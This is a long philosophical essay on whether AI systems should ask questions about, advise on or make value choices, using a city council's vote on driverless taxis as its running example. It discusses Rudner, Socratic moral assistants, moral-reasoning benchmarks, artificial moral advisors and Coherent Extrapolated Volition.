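People still have to make value choices after they have chosen which question to ask. Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner would want much more confidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. He also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists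 had insisted on being that the first atomic explosion would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had consciously asked themselves how sure they should be.

Rudner gave no formula, but a simple one expresses his point. Suppose the evidence makes it 80% likely that the taxis are safer than human drivers, so *p* = 0.8. Let C1 be the cost of accepting this claim if it is false, which includes the extra injuries. Let C2 be the cost of rejecting it if it is true, which includes the injuries human drivers go on causing and the trips the wheelchair user cannot make. Accepting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C1, and rejecting has an expected cost of *p* × C2. Accepting is therefore the better choice when

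*p* > C1 / (C1 + C2).

Two councillors can agree on all the evidence and still reach opposite verdicts:

| | C1 | C2 | Probability needed | Expected cost of accepting | Expected cost of rejecting | Verdict at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fears a wrong yes far more | 9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 | 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 | No |
| Fears both mistakes equally | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 | 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 | Yes |

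At a probability of 0.8, the answer depends only on how bad a wrong yes is relative to a wrong no, and it changes from yes to no when a wrong yes is four times as bad. More data might raise the probability above 0.9 and end the councillors' disagreement. Until then, they disagree only about how much each mistake matters. If an AI system just tells them that the taxis are safer, it has used some threshold, and they should ask what it was.

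The system could report the 0.8 and stop there. Critics of this line of argument had already said that a scientist's job is only to determine the probability, and Jeffrey (1956) later defended the view that scientists neither accept nor reject hypotheses. Rudner replied to those critics that anybody who reports a probability of 0.8 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.8. That is true, and the number may depend on debatable choices about which cities' records to include. But reporting it still leaves the choice between 9 to 1 and 1 to 1 to the councillors, who have the authority to make it, and lets an insurer with different costs use the same figure.

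Wavell objected that Rudner had shown this only for applied science, where people act on a hypothesis for medical or social purposes, and not for research that aims purely at knowledge. He may be right, but the council's problem is applied. Rudner's argument also doesn't allow the councillors to believe whatever suits them. Elliott (2011) explains that many philosophers let values influence how much evidence to demand, but don't let them serve as reasons to accept a claim. For example, wanting the licence fees is not a reason to believe that the taxis are safe. However, wanting something is often a good reason for choosing what to study.

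Rudner did not rely on the choice of questions. He thought that argument "utterly too frail", because an opponent can say that scientists choose a problem before the science starts. That objection matters little here, since a value choice made before the science starts is still a value choice. His own argument more directly supports Branas and Levine's other demand, that people make the final judgement of the evidence. It also shows a gap in their list. They let AI select methods and analyse data, and either job can include setting the confidence level, where Rudner located the value judgement.

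### Feeling that one has seen every side

A person may not notice that an AI system has narrowed her view. Lisa Messeri and Molly Crockett (2024) warned in *Nature* of "illusions of understanding", in which people believe they understand more than they do, and of monocultures, in which a few ways of doing research crowd out the others. The two problems can make each other worse. A councillor who has read fifty fluent candidate questions may feel she has seen every side, though all fifty presuppose that the taxis are coming. If she had started with a blank page, she might at least have noticed how little she knew.

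Others have since been more optimistic. Binz, West and colleagues (2025) asked four groups of scientists how language models should affect research. One group, Schulz and colleagues, argued that working with a model is not fundamentally different from working with a human collaborator. Human colleagues can also leave someone with a false sense of understanding. Heidari and Mohseni add that people can gain genuine understanding with AI's help.

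These answers deal better with shallow understanding than with missing questions. An examiner can test whether a student understands the question she chose, but will find it harder to identify the questions she never considered, particularly if the examiner consulted the same system. The comparison with colleagues has a similar weakness, because colleagues usually differ from one another, while thousands of researchers can take advice from a single model.

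### Where a question comes from and who adopts it

The main reply to Branas and Levine is that people become responsible for a question when they adopt it, wherever it came from. Whether the council gets a question from a lobbyist, a schoolchild or an AI system, it has to explain why it used its only study on that question. The question's source is neither an excuse nor a reason to be ashamed. This is already the practice in science, where a doctoral student often gets her first research question from her supervisor but her examiners still expect her to defend it. Heidari and Mohseni's test relies on the same idea when it requires a named researcher to answer for each question.

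This reply fits one current approach to authorship. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) describes a proposal by scholars and journal editors that accountability for the research should determine who counts as an author. Levy (2024) disagrees, arguing in *Responsibility is not required for authorship* that a scientific author need not be answerable for a paper. As one option, he suggests requiring only local responsibility for an intellectual contribution. That would be enough here, because somebody could answer for the choice of question without being able to defend every measurement.

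It is also easier to check whether a researcher has adopted a question than where the question came from. A rule about origins depends on honest disclosure, but a reviewer can ask any author why the question was worth studying.

The reply is that nobody can adopt a question that the shortlist omits. A researcher given ten questions may have excellent reasons for choosing one and full authority to reject the others, but is still choosing from those ten. Heidari and Mohseni see part of this problem, warning that a few companies could steer researchers towards certain questions just by how they design their systems. They suggest publicly governed or open models, and funders who deliberately keep a wide range of questions open.

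I think the rejoinder is right about shortlists, but people write incomplete shortlists too.

 

Heidari and Mohseni concede that the people whom research affects have little say in most of its questions even now, because researchers and their funders do the choosing. An AI system that had been given the residents' complaints might list the wheelchair user's problem even if the councillors missed it. The danger is relying on one source, or closing the list before others can add to it.

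A council could keep much of what Branas and Levine want without banning machine-written questions. Residents and staff would write down their questions before anybody consulted the AI system. The staff would then add the system's suggestions, and the council would publish the whole list and leave it open for a month. The order matters because people tend to anchor on what they see first. Heidari and Mohseni give this reason for advising researchers to interpret their results before asking AI. They treat the advice only as good practice, since nobody can check the order when researchers work in private. A council does much of its work in public, so residents could check that it had asked them first. This would take the council some time, and a busy one might be tempted to skip the first step.

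### Using AI to examine ends

Dewey's argument can also support bringing AI in early. If people improve their ends by studying means and consequences, a system that finds consequences they had overlooked helps them examine those ends. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dewey thought deliberation was more intelligent when people defined their problem clearly, imagined feasible solutions and estimated the consequences fully and accurately. An AI system could help with all three. A strict ban on machine-written questions would stop it from asking the councillors, for example, what they would do about night travel if no taxi company ever applied, and that question could show them that they wanted something other than taxis.

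Dewey would probably have treated the ban as a hypothesis. He objected to moral rules that demand unquestioning obedience, because they stop people from learning better ways to live. On his view, a university could try Branas and Levine's rule in some departments, compare the resulting questions, and keep the rule if people valued the results.

Dewey's theory also limits what AI can contribute. It holds that people test a value judgement by acting on it and finding out whether they value the result. An AI system's forecast that residents will prefer quieter streets is therefore a hypothesis, however accurate its earlier forecasts were, and no one can confirm it until the residents have lived with quieter streets. Eames asked whether Dewey had adequately explained how immediate liking connects with the thinking that follows it. If the connection is weak, residents could study an excellent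 list of consequences and still want what they wanted before.

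## The view that AI should question people about their values

An AI system could ask the councillors what they would do about night travel if no taxi company applied. It would then be taking part in a discussion of ends without settling it. Some philosophers think AI could help people most with moral questions by asking about their values and objecting to their reasoning, as long as it left the verdict to them.

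### Six kinds of help

*Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (Lara and Deckers, 2019) proposes using conversation with an AI for "moral enhancement", which means making people morally better. Other philosophers had proposed doing this with drugs or brain stimulation. Lara and Deckers took the idea of questioning people about their values from Socrates, who compared himself to a midwife because he helped other people give birth to their own knowledge.

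Lara and Deckers rejected handing moral decisions entirely to machines. They were also dissatisfied with a milder proposal by Savulescu and Maslen, in which users rank their values and the system recommends what to do. A councillor could rank safety first and access second, and the system would recommend how to vote. But she would never have to work out how her ranking led to that vote, so she would be no better at judging for herself if the system broke down. Lara and Deckers also doubted that she would rethink her ranking once a seemingly reliable system had based its advice on it.

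Their own assistant starts without a list of values. The user gives a first answer, the system examines it through questions, and the user decides whether to keep it. They describe six kinds of help, which might produce these questions for a councillor who wants to admit the taxis:

| Kind of help | Possible question |
|---|---|
| Checking facts | Did you know that the collision figures come from cities without snow? |
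| Clarifying concepts | Does "access" mean that a taxi comes, or that a wheelchair fits inside it? |
| Testing the logic | The taxis worked in one city, but what makes that city like this one? |
| Comparing the view with ethical theories, common sense and the law | Most people would want to help drivers who lose their work. Why don't you? |
| Warning about the user's condition | You slept four hours last night. Could this wait until tomorrow? |
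| Carrying out the decision | Would a condition in the permit secure the night service you want? |

The warning about sleep would require sensors that monitor the user's body, and many councillors would presumably refuse them. The other kinds of help need only a conversation and good sources.

Some teaching programs already worked a little like this. Lara and Deckers mention one about Dax Cowart, who was severely burned in an accident and wanted his doctors to stop treating him. It showed interviews with Cowart, his doctor, his mother and others. From time to time it asked the user whether the doctors should let him die, then presented information that might change the user's mind.

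Lara and Deckers think that such conversations build the capacity to decide because the user herself has to find reasons, see where they fail and repair them. They expect her to need less prompting with practice. They also expect a good argument to change what people feel as well as what they think, especially when people regard the conclusion as their own. These predictions are plausible, but Lara and Deckers did not test them on users.

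### Autonomy and neutral questions

Lara (2021), in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, gives a fuller argument based on autonomy. He defines autonomy as self-determination, which doesn't depend on how many options a person has. To be autonomous in his sense, a person must identify with the values behind her action after thinking about them, and must have enough confidence and self-control to act on them.

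On this account, the freedom to reject advice is not enough. A councillor who could overrule her adviser but accepts its recommendation without reflection hasn't made the values behind it her own. Nudges change how a choice is presented so that people are more likely to pick one option. Lara has the same complaint about nudges that exploit mental shortcuts, but he doesn't object to those that make people stop and think.

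Lara calls his version of the assistant SocrAI. Its designers would program it with standards of good reasoning, such as clear concepts and respect for the facts, but not with substantive values such as equality. Lara considers the objection that this would only train people to argue well for whatever they already wanted. He replies that many moral positions fail once they have to be consistent, clear and factually sound. Some do, but a councillor who cares only about licence fees could pass all three tests. Lara accepts that several irreconcilable positions may survive, and he thinks that seeing a range of them helps people choose for themselves.

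The standards are also less neutral than they look. Suppose a councillor justifies one vote by everyone's happiness and another by respect for individuals, even when that reduces happiness. Lara and Deckers want the assistant to press her for a higher criterion that reconciles the two. Weber thought that ultimate values conflict irreconcilably, so he would say that there may be no such criterion. The councillor could reply that both matter and that she weighs them case by case, and she would be making no logical mistake. An assistant that kept asking for the higher criterion would be taking a side in an old philosophical dispute.

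### Inspiration and authority

In *Rage against the authority machines*, Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024) distinguish two ways of learning from someone to explain what questions can do that advice cannot. If Rahij tells Sonja that it is raining, she defers to him. If he points to the window, she sees the rain for herself, and her knowledge no longer depends on his honesty. They want artificial moral advisers to be "inspiration machines", which work like Rahij's pointing, rather than "authority machines", which give advice for people to follow. Authority here means being a trusted source, not having the right to make a choice for a city.

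They give three reasons not to defer on moral matters. First, someone who knows that an act is wrong but not why will struggle with a new case. Second, people owe it to their community to use their own moral judgement. Those who merely defer benefit from other people's efforts without contributing, and they leave an authority's mistakes unchallenged. Third, virtue takes practice, like playing an instrument. The second reason applies especially well to a councillor, because residents elected her to exercise judgement on their behalf.

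A system that asks questions is not necessarily an inspiration machine. As Landes and colleagues point out, asking a diner whether she is *sure* she wants steak and not the vegan pizza can amount to telling her what to order, while a flat statement can inspire her if she treats it as something to argue with. The user's attitude therefore matters as much as the wording, and designers only partly control that attitude. A user who trusts the system too much will take its questions as hints, and one who trusts it too little won't think about them. Landes and colleagues favour the Socratic assistant, but they admit that striking this balance would take a lot of work.

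In *The Maieutic Machine*, the computer scientist Francesca Rossi proposes judging an AI system that questions people by how it affects their thinking. "Maieutic" comes from the Greek word for midwifery. Developers mostly ask whether a system's answers are accurate, relevant and clear. Rossi would also ask whether the conversation helped the person clarify a belief or notice an assumption, and whether they formed their own judgement or just adopted the system's. She doesn't think that approving an AI's recommendation is enough to preserve human agency. The programme officer who signs for 900 proposals a month has the same problem. Rossi also doesn't want a machine that answers everything with a question, since people sometimes need information or direct advice.

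Rossi's test is good but hard to apply. Users may not be able to say whether their thinking improved, because they may have the illusions of understanding that Messeri and Crockett warned about. It would be better to ask the councillor a week later to explain, without the assistant's help, her position and the best objection to it. That would show whether she could reason about the taxis, but not whether the assistant had pushed her towards her conclusion.

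### A conversation about the taxis

Suppose a councillor tells her assistant that she will vote for the taxis because they are safe and safety comes first.

The assistant first tells her that the collision records come from three cities where it rarely freezes, and asks whether that matters to her. She says it does, and that she would want a winter test before the vote.

The assistant next asks how putting safety first fits with her vote last year against a lower speed limit. The staff expected the limit to prevent ten injuries a year, but she opposed it because it would have slowed the buses. She admits that the two don't fit. Either safety is only one of several things she cares about, or she voted wrongly. She cannot consistently keep both the principle and the vote, but logic doesn't determine which she should give up. If the assistant told her which, it would be making the value choice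 for her.

Then the assistant asks how somebody in a wheelchair would board one of these taxis at night. She had counted disabled residents among the people who would benefit, but now realises that nobody has checked whether the vehicles have ramps.

The assistant steers her with its last question: "Since you don't want to leave disabled residents stranded for another winter, wouldn't a one-year trial be a sensible start?" The question presupposes that refusing the taxis would leave these residents stranded, although the council could pay for a late bus, and it mentions only one option. The assistant could have asked what the council might do about night travel with or without the taxis.

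The earlier questions also steered her somewhat, because the assistant chose to bring up the vote on the speed limit. If it had picked a vote in which she did put safety first, she would probably have become more confident in her principle. The question about ramps was useful, but it is no substitute for hearing from the wheelchair user, who may care more about the fare. Lara suggests using virtual reality to help people see a situation from someone else's position. The council could also invite the wheelchair user to a meeting.

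### Testing the models' moral reasoning

To ask the councillor useful questions, a model has to follow moral reasoning and notice where it goes wrong. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could do this, because most earlier tests had scored only a model's final verdict. The paper divided the reasoning into two steps. A model first turns an abstract value into a rule for the situation. Fairness might become the rule that the city should not give the centre a service the outer districts cannot get. The model then works out whether the consequences of each possible action satisfy the rule.

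Galatolo and colleagues used two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o to write 40 dilemmas, along with good and bad reasoning about them. Judges from a pool of eight people, all graduate students or above, rated the reasoning. Eighteen openly available models then rated the same reasoning and wrote their own. Another model, trained on the human ratings, graded the reasoning they wrote. Each model's overall score combined the two tasks, with a penalty for ratings far from the human ones.

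The best model, Qwen 2.5 with 32 billion parameters, scored 62.19 out of 100, and the worst scored 24.53. Larger models generally did better, although in three of the four model families the largest model scored lower than the second largest.

The models found it harder to derive a rule from a value than to apply one. When they rated reasoning, they matched the human rating at most 42% of the time on deriving rules and 71% on applying them. Part of this gap comes from the rating scales, since the first task offered five ratings and the second only two. But when the models wrote their own reasoning, which the grader marked as good or bad, there was still a gap, with highest pass rates of 80% for deriving rules and 98% for applying them. These pass rates are uncertain, because the grader had agreed with the human judges only 75% of the time on each task. It was also a Qwen model, so it may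 have favoured the winner's style.

Turning fairness into a rule about taxis involves a value choice, so in a Socratic conversation the councillor should do it herself. The model would have to notice when her rule didn't follow from her value and ask a helpful question about it. The benchmark tests only some of the first skill, and it can't test the second because it includes no conversation. Galatolo and colleagues also left out closed models and "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and much stronger systems have appeared since. The scores are therefore a poor guide to what the best current systems can do.

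### Testing four personas

Wu, Wang and Liu (2026), in *The Art of Midwifery in LLMs*, came closer to testing a conversation. They instructed five models (Kimi-2.5, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-5, Claude-4.5-Sonnet and Gemini-3) to play four personas:

- A Socratic questioner exposes inconsistencies and refuses to give direct answers.
- A guardian angel listens and comforts.
- A rational counsellor weighs costs and principles.
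- A virtue exemplar combines the other three approaches as the situation requires.

Each model played each persona in six dilemmas. In one, a pregnant woman has learned that her fetus has Down syndrome, and in another, an employee has discovered fraud at work. In three scripted messages, the user asked for help, then expressed distress or doubt, and finally asked what the model would choose in the user's place. Raters scored the 360 resulting replies from 1 to 7 on six qualities: support for the user's autonomy, help with thinking, recognition of emotion, value neutrality, constructive challenge and relationship building.

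| Persona | Average score | Balance | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Socratic questioner | 5.950 | 0.773 | 4.599 |
| Guardian angel | 5.917 | 0.822 | 4.864 |
| Rational counsellor | 4.022 | 0.777 | 3.125 |
| Virtue exemplar | 5.639 | 0.951 | 5.363 |

The Socratic questioner had the highest average but came third overall. Wu and colleagues multiplied each average by a balance score, defined as

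balance = 1 − (standard deviation across the six qualities ÷ average).

The final score is therefore the average minus the standard deviation. The Socratic questioner was good at supporting autonomy and thinking but responded poorly to emotion, so the formula lowered its score for being uneven. That may be right for a woman who has just had a frightening scan result. A councillor preparing for a vote might prefer sharp questions to sympathy, and the average, or even the score for constructive challenge alone, could be a better guide for her. The virtue exemplar won partly because Wu and colleagues decided that an assistant should be good at everything, which is itself a value choice.

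The ratings have weaknesses too. Two people compared their scores on about a fifth of the conversations, and the principal researcher then rated the rest alone. The transcripts had no persona labels, but a persona that keeps answering questions with questions is easy to recognise.

A more basic limit is that the study used scripted users, so nobody was really asking for help. Wu and colleagues think people should judge a moral assistant by whether it furthers the user's moral development, which is close to Rossi's test. Scripted users have no moral development to measure, so the study measured whether the replies looked helpful to raters. Finding out whether the replies actually help would take experiments with real users.

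### Leading questions

A skilled lawyer can get a witness to tell the lawyer's story by asking yes-or-no questions. A series of questions from an AI system might likewise lead a councillor as firmly as advice would. Rossi concedes this, and adds that people may find the influence harder to recognise because questions seem less directive than statements. Some of Lara and Deckers's sample questions presuppose a verdict. For example, one asks whether the user is aware that her claim has no scientific basis.

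A series of questions can steer someone toward an answer even when each question is fair. Suppose an assistant asks one councillor how many people human drivers injured last year, whether she would accept a new road layout that cut injuries by a third, and what she would say to the next injured cyclist. It asks her colleague who will repay the taxi drivers' car loans, whether the company could raise fares once the drivers have gone, and what he would say to a driver with two children. A conscientious councillor would want to consider all six questions. But these two might well vote differently after hearing only three each, and both would feel that they had reached the answer through their own reasoning.

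That feeling could make the influence stronger. Lara and Deckers expect people to take more pride in their own decisions, and they predict that an assistant would persuade people better than a human could. They count this as an advantage, but it is one only if the questions don't favor particular answers. In 2019 they also suggested that an assistant could win more trust by matching the user's personality and emotional state. By 2021 Lara had changed his mind and wanted designers to avoid such techniques, along with any human or animal form, so that users would stay emotionally independent.

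One design response is to ask opposing questions. Rossi wants the system to offer alternative ways of framing an issue, and it could also follow each question that counts against the user's view with one that counts in its favour. The first councillor would then hear about the car loans as well. But somebody has to decide what the opposing question is. The counterpart to a question about injuries might concern jobs, or whether the city should spend the money on buses instead. Even a balanced pair of questions about how to run the taxis leaves out whether to have them. Balance can also mislead people when the evidence is lopsided, since equal numbers of questions may suggest that both sides have equally good evidence.

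Another reply is to disclose the system's aims. Lara would let users pause the conversation and ask where the assistant's data came from and why they should trust the source. A developer could also publish the system's instructions and the names of its funders. The councillor would want to know if the taxi company was one of them. But developers can disclose only the aims they know about. Lara wants SocrAI to learn from experience which approaches work, and it might learn a bias nobody intended. The council's staff could check for this by presenting the same case once as a supporter of the taxis and once as an opponent, then comparing how hard the assistant pressed each. This would reveal an obvious bias, but not an omission that affected both sides equally, such as never mentioning buses.

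A third reply is that the assistant should gradually withdraw its help. Wu and colleagues borrow the idea of scaffolding, in which a teacher helps with what a learner cannot yet do alone and removes that help as the learner improves. The assistant might raise objections to the councillor's views for the first few months, then ask her to write her own before it offered any, and eventually leave her to prepare without it. This would make her less dependent on the system, but it might not undo any earlier steering, because she could go on asking only the kinds of questions it had taught her to ask. A company that earns money from regular use also has little reason to build a product its customers will stop needing. Wu and colleagues' three-message conversations were too short to test withdrawal.

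Unlike somebody alone with a chatbot, a councillor has to defend her view to colleagues who disagree with her. If her assistant never asked about the drivers' loans, a colleague may. This protection is weaker if they all prepared with the same assistant.

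## The view that AI may make some value choices

A councillor who has argued everything through with her colleagues can still vote badly because she is tired, or because one collision she saw influences her more than two hundred she read about. Some philosophers think AI could weigh such choices more fairly than people do. Their proposals range from an adviser that anyone may ignore to a machine that acts for all of humanity, based on its estimate of what people would want.

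### An adviser that applies the user's own principles

*The Artificial Moral Advisor* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017) starts with the example of a woman who wants to recycle an empty cup because she cares about the environment. She often picks the wrong bin because she doesn't know what the cup is made of or where the contents of each bin go. Public policy can also fail to reflect people's values. Plague outbreaks in Zaire and India in the 1990s led to military quarantines, while HIV, tuberculosis and malaria did not, although they caused more illness and death. Most people think needless quarantine is wrong, but an unfamiliar outbreak alarms them more than a familiar disease.

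Giubilini and Savulescu think people fall short of their own standards in several ways. People misjudge facts, for instance when fear of an outcome makes it seem more likely. They depart from their principles, as when racist intuitions distort the judgement of someone committed to equality. Even when they judge well, they may not act on their judgement, sometimes because of something as ordinary as low blood sugar.

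The proposed adviser would gather information and rank the available options by moral criteria the user had given it. If the user could not state her criteria, she would answer questions about particular situations, and the program would work out rules from her answers. A councillor's adviser might learn that she minds injuries to pedestrians more than to passengers, then rank the possible permit conditions accordingly. Researchers have begun to build such advisers from language models, and *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor* describes one that combines several models.

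Giubilini and Savulescu model the adviser on the philosopher Roderick Firth's "ideal observer", an imaginary person who knows every non-moral fact, can hold all of them in mind at once, has no stake in the matter, feels no passion about it and is always consistent. Firth used the observer to explain what moral statements mean, and its reactions would not depend on who was asking. The adviser's verdicts would depend on the user, because it works out what the user ought to do given the user's own principles. The user chooses the ends and can refuse the advice, so Giubilini and Savulescu are not proposing to delegate the choice.

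Their adviser could still make value choices in less obvious ways. A councillor who says she cares about safety and access has not said how much of one she would give up for the other. If the program infers this from her answers about other cases, it has made that choice for her, and she may not notice. A panel of moral experts would also make a value choice for all users by programming "moral filters" into every copy, so that it never advised anyone to kill or steal. Giubilini and Savulescu admit that stealing can be right, for example to save someone from starvation, and accept that the adviser would be unreliable in such cases. They defend the filters by comparing them to the basic principles that liberal societies already enforce on everybody.

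Some of the advice would be unwelcome. The adviser might tell a user who wants to do as much good as possible, for everyone equally, to give half her income to charity. She could give a third instead, or decide that she doesn't hold that principle after all. She would be working towards what philosophers call "reflective equilibrium", in which a person's principles fit her judgements about particular cases. Giubilini and Savulescu count such surprising advice as an advantage, because it makes people examine their principles.

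### Machines as moral experts

In *Artificial moral experts*, Rodríguez-López and Rueda (2023) argue that some people are moral experts and that some AI systems could be too. They define a moral expert as someone who knows what people ought to do, or who can at least help them see what they have good moral reasons to do.

One objection to moral expertise is that experts need objective truths to be experts about, and morality may have none. Rodríguez-López and Rueda reply that critics can rank films and economists can give well-reasoned answers, though much in both fields depends on value judgements. Another objection is that moral philosophers disagree. Rodríguez-López and Rueda answer that doctors disagree too, and that a sensible patient gets a second opinion. A third is that everyone already has a moral sense, and they reply that some people use theirs better than others. They also think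 consulting an expert is compatible with autonomy, since each person decides whom to ask and whether to follow the advice.

These replies make it plausible that moral expertise exists, but an ethics expert would have no more authority over the council than the taxi company's engineers do.

Rodríguez-López and Rueda also defend some deference. Many philosophers think an adult should not act on someone else's moral judgement without understanding the reasons. But Rodríguez-López and Rueda think relying on a trusted expert can be wise when a decision is urgent or the reasons are too hard to follow, because doing the right thing has some value even without understanding why it is right. They mention a man who reacts hastily and regrets it once he has cooled down. His friend immediately reacts in the way he will wish, a few days later, that he had. By his own standards she gets the answers right,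 so he has a reason to follow her.

They don't extend this defence to machines. They have in mind Lara and Deckers's Socratic assistant, which gives no verdicts to defer to, and they call uncritical deference to any such system undesirable. Their artificial expert therefore only advises. *Limitations of Computational Morality* objects that they assume moral expertise is possible and machines could have it, and that nobody has yet tested this assumption against theories of moral knowledge.

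### What people would want on reflection

The friend in the example is useful because she anticipates what the man will think later. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a very powerful AI should do something like this for all of humanity.

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a wiki entry on the online forum LessWrong, explains the basic idea with an example. Fred wants a diamond and chooses box A, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this and wants to help Fred would give him box B, because his choice was based on a factual mistake.

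Yudkowsky's proposal corrects people's wishes for much more than missing facts. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* quotes a definition based on what people would wish for if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they would like to be, and had "grown up farther together". The machine would act on these wishes only where they agree. In the later version in Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, the machine considers what most people now alive would want if they knew everything it knew, could take in all the arguments, and had better self-knowledge and self-control. Nearly all of them might still want not to be turned into paperclips, the stock example of what a powerful AI with a trivial goal could make out of everything.

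The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed the idea in *Superintelligence* (2014) as a case of what he called indirect normativity, in which people give a machine a method for finding the right goals instead of the goals themselves. He reasoned that people in every past age held moral views that now look badly wrong. Some of today's views are presumably wrong too, and programming them into an immensely powerful machine could make the mistakes permanent.

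This proposal does delegate the choice, because people would choose the method and the machine would then determine what to pursue without further input from them. But Arbital recommends it only for developers who are extremely confident that they can make a very advanced AI pursue such a complicated target, so it is not meant for a city council or for current systems.

*Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who hopes to become chief with a computer scientist who wants to know how a mathematical game ends. What people want depends on how they live, so these two would probably not want the same things even if they both knew more. The machine's answer could also depend on the order in which it considered the arguments, or on which of a person's traits it treated as the ones she wished she had. Two reasonable methods might produce different wishes, and choosing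 between the methods would be a value choice. Nobody could check what humanity would have wanted in the way that Fred can open the box to see whether his helper was right.

### The reasoning behind the proposals

The proposals hand over very different amounts, but they share an argument:

1. People judge partially and inconsistently, and interested parties can easily influence them.
2. A machine could know more, treat like cases alike and have no stake in the outcome.
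3. People already rely on others who judge better than they do, such as doctors and lawyers.
4. So when a machine judges better, people should rely on it.

The claim about people has good support. Heidari and Mohseni, who want people to direct science, concede that human judgement can be slow, biased or captured by narrow interests. In *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021) propose using AI to deal with ignorance, confusion and bias in moral judgement, with the allocation of kidneys for transplant as their test case. Their method combines programming moral principles into a system with training it on human judgements. A patient whose doctor has to choose a recipient at three in the morning might well prefer a system that applies the same standards at any hour.

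The claim about machines is weaker, because a machine with no interests of its own can still serve its owner's. Lara and Deckers worry that the designers of a moral decision-maker might build in their own goals. A taxi company would also find it easier to influence one system used by fifty cities than to influence fifty councils.

The comparison with doctors supports less than it seems to, because patients mostly rely on doctors to help them achieve their goals, not to choose those goals. A surgeon can tell a patient that an operation offers two more years of life with much more pain, but she isn't trained to judge whether the years are worth the pain to him.

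The conclusion is also ambiguous, because relying on a machine can mean taking its advice or letting it decide. The argument as it stands supports only taking advice. To justify delegation, people would need a reason not to trust themselves to follow the advice. Giubilini and Savulescu give one such reason, which is that people can fail to act on their own judgement. Someone who always means to give to charity but never does can set up a monthly payment, and a council that repeatedly gives in to the loudest lobby could commit in advance to following a ranking. This is a good argument for delegating a value choice, but it works only for people who already have a goal and want help keeping to it.

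### Objections that better machines could weaken

Lara and Deckers call the complete delegation of moral decisions to a machine "exhaustive enhancement". People would obey the machine either because it controlled them directly, for instance through a brain implant, or because a political system punished disobedience. Lara and Deckers make five objections to this, some of which are partly about what computers could do in 2019.

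Lara and Deckers argue that no computer can make a moral decision, and they knew of none more sensitive to people's moral interests than a deckchair. In their example, a man named Geoff, who grew up eating mussels, finds animals on a beach that look like mussels but belong to a species no human has ever seen. He decides to cook them. If the animals spoke to him just before he boiled them, he might be touched and change his mind. Lara and Deckers expected a computer to go on treating them as mussels, because it relies on parameters that somebody specified beforehand.

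A current language model would very probably object to boiling an animal that had just spoken, so this now looks wrong as a prediction about behaviour. Lara and Deckers also claim that moral judgement requires emotional sensitivity and that a machine can only imitate it, which no such behaviour can refute. They may be right, but a machine that judged nothing in their sense might still give good moral advice, just as a thermometer gives useful readings without feeling heat. Their claim is a stronger objection to making the machine answerable for its decisions than to listening to its advice.

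They also point out that programmers make mistakes and that a short circuit can damage a system. Better engineering can make these failures less common, and people make mistakes too. But an error in a system that everybody obeys affects everybody, and after a few years of obedience there may be nobody left who would notice it.

Lara and Deckers's objection about moral progress is also partly about technology. Many people in the nineteenth century accepted slavery, and a machine that fixed their values would have preserved it. Lara and Deckers thought any machine would have this problem because it could only simulate judgements. A system that kept learning might revise its views, and Yudkowsky's proposal is designed to avoid freezing today's values. However, Lara and Deckers also borrow John Stuart Mill's argument that people can challenge an established morality only if somebody proposes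 an alternative. Compulsory obedience suppresses alternatives even if the machine revises its values every year, and it would leave people with no practice in objecting when a revision was for the worse.

### Objections that would apply to any machine

People have no agreed moral theory to give a machine. Philosophers disagree about whether to judge an act by its consequences, by duties, by the agreements people could reasonably make or by the character it shows, and these theories can recommend different acts. Lara and Deckers think that letting people choose among several machines would make things worse, because people who had handed their judgement to different machines could no longer reach agreement by arguing.

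A system that learned from people's actual judgements would have the same problem. Researchers at MIT asked more than two million people how driverless cars should act in moral dilemmas, and found that the answers varied significantly between cultures. More computing power would help measure this disagreement more precisely, but wouldn't remove it. But city councils don't have an agreed moral theory either, and they make decisions by voting. The disagreement is therefore a good objection to letting a machine decide on the grounds that it knows the moral truth, but a much weaker one to letting it handle some of a community's choices because the community voted for that.

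Lara and Deckers's remaining objection is that people would lose their sense of morality. If people cannot tell right from wrong, they cannot tell whether the machine can, so they would obey it on blind faith. If they can tell, they may stop practising and lose the ability, which the philosopher Shannon Vallor calls moral deskilling. Better machines would make this worse by giving people less reason to practise. Still, somebody who lets a program choose the right recycling bin has plenty of other moral decisions to practise on. The loss depends on how many choices people hand over and how much those choices matter to them.

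### A correctly predicted referendum

A machine might perfectly predict what people value, which is a more modest task than finding the moral truth. Heidari and Mohseni ask why such a machine should not choose science's research questions. They answer with their comparison to an election, which a perfect forecast of the winner could not replace. They would still welcome systems that aggregate people's preferences and propose research agendas.

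Suppose the council plans a referendum on the taxis. Its AI system predicts that 40,000 residents will vote and that 54% will say yes, and it is right about every ballot. The vote would cost as much as running a night bus for a year. The council could announce the result without holding it, admit the taxis and spend the money on the bus.

Heidari and Mohseni argue that values "are not fixed facts waiting to be discovered", because people form them partly by deliberating. Suppose the 54% that the system predicted is the result after a six-week campaign, in which 3,000 residents switch from no to yes when they hear the wheelchair user speak. Without them, the taxis would get only 18,600 votes and the proposal would fail. If the council cancels the referendum, those 3,000 people never hear her and keep opposing the taxis. Most voters would then oppose a decision that the council claimed to have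 made in their name. Yudkowsky's proposal has this problem much more severely, since it would act on opinions people might form only after far more thought than anyone has time for.

The residents who would have voted no also lose the chance a referendum gives them to persuade their neighbours, which is part of having an equal say. Even if the system correctly predicted that they would have failed, many of them would still think the council owed them the attempt.

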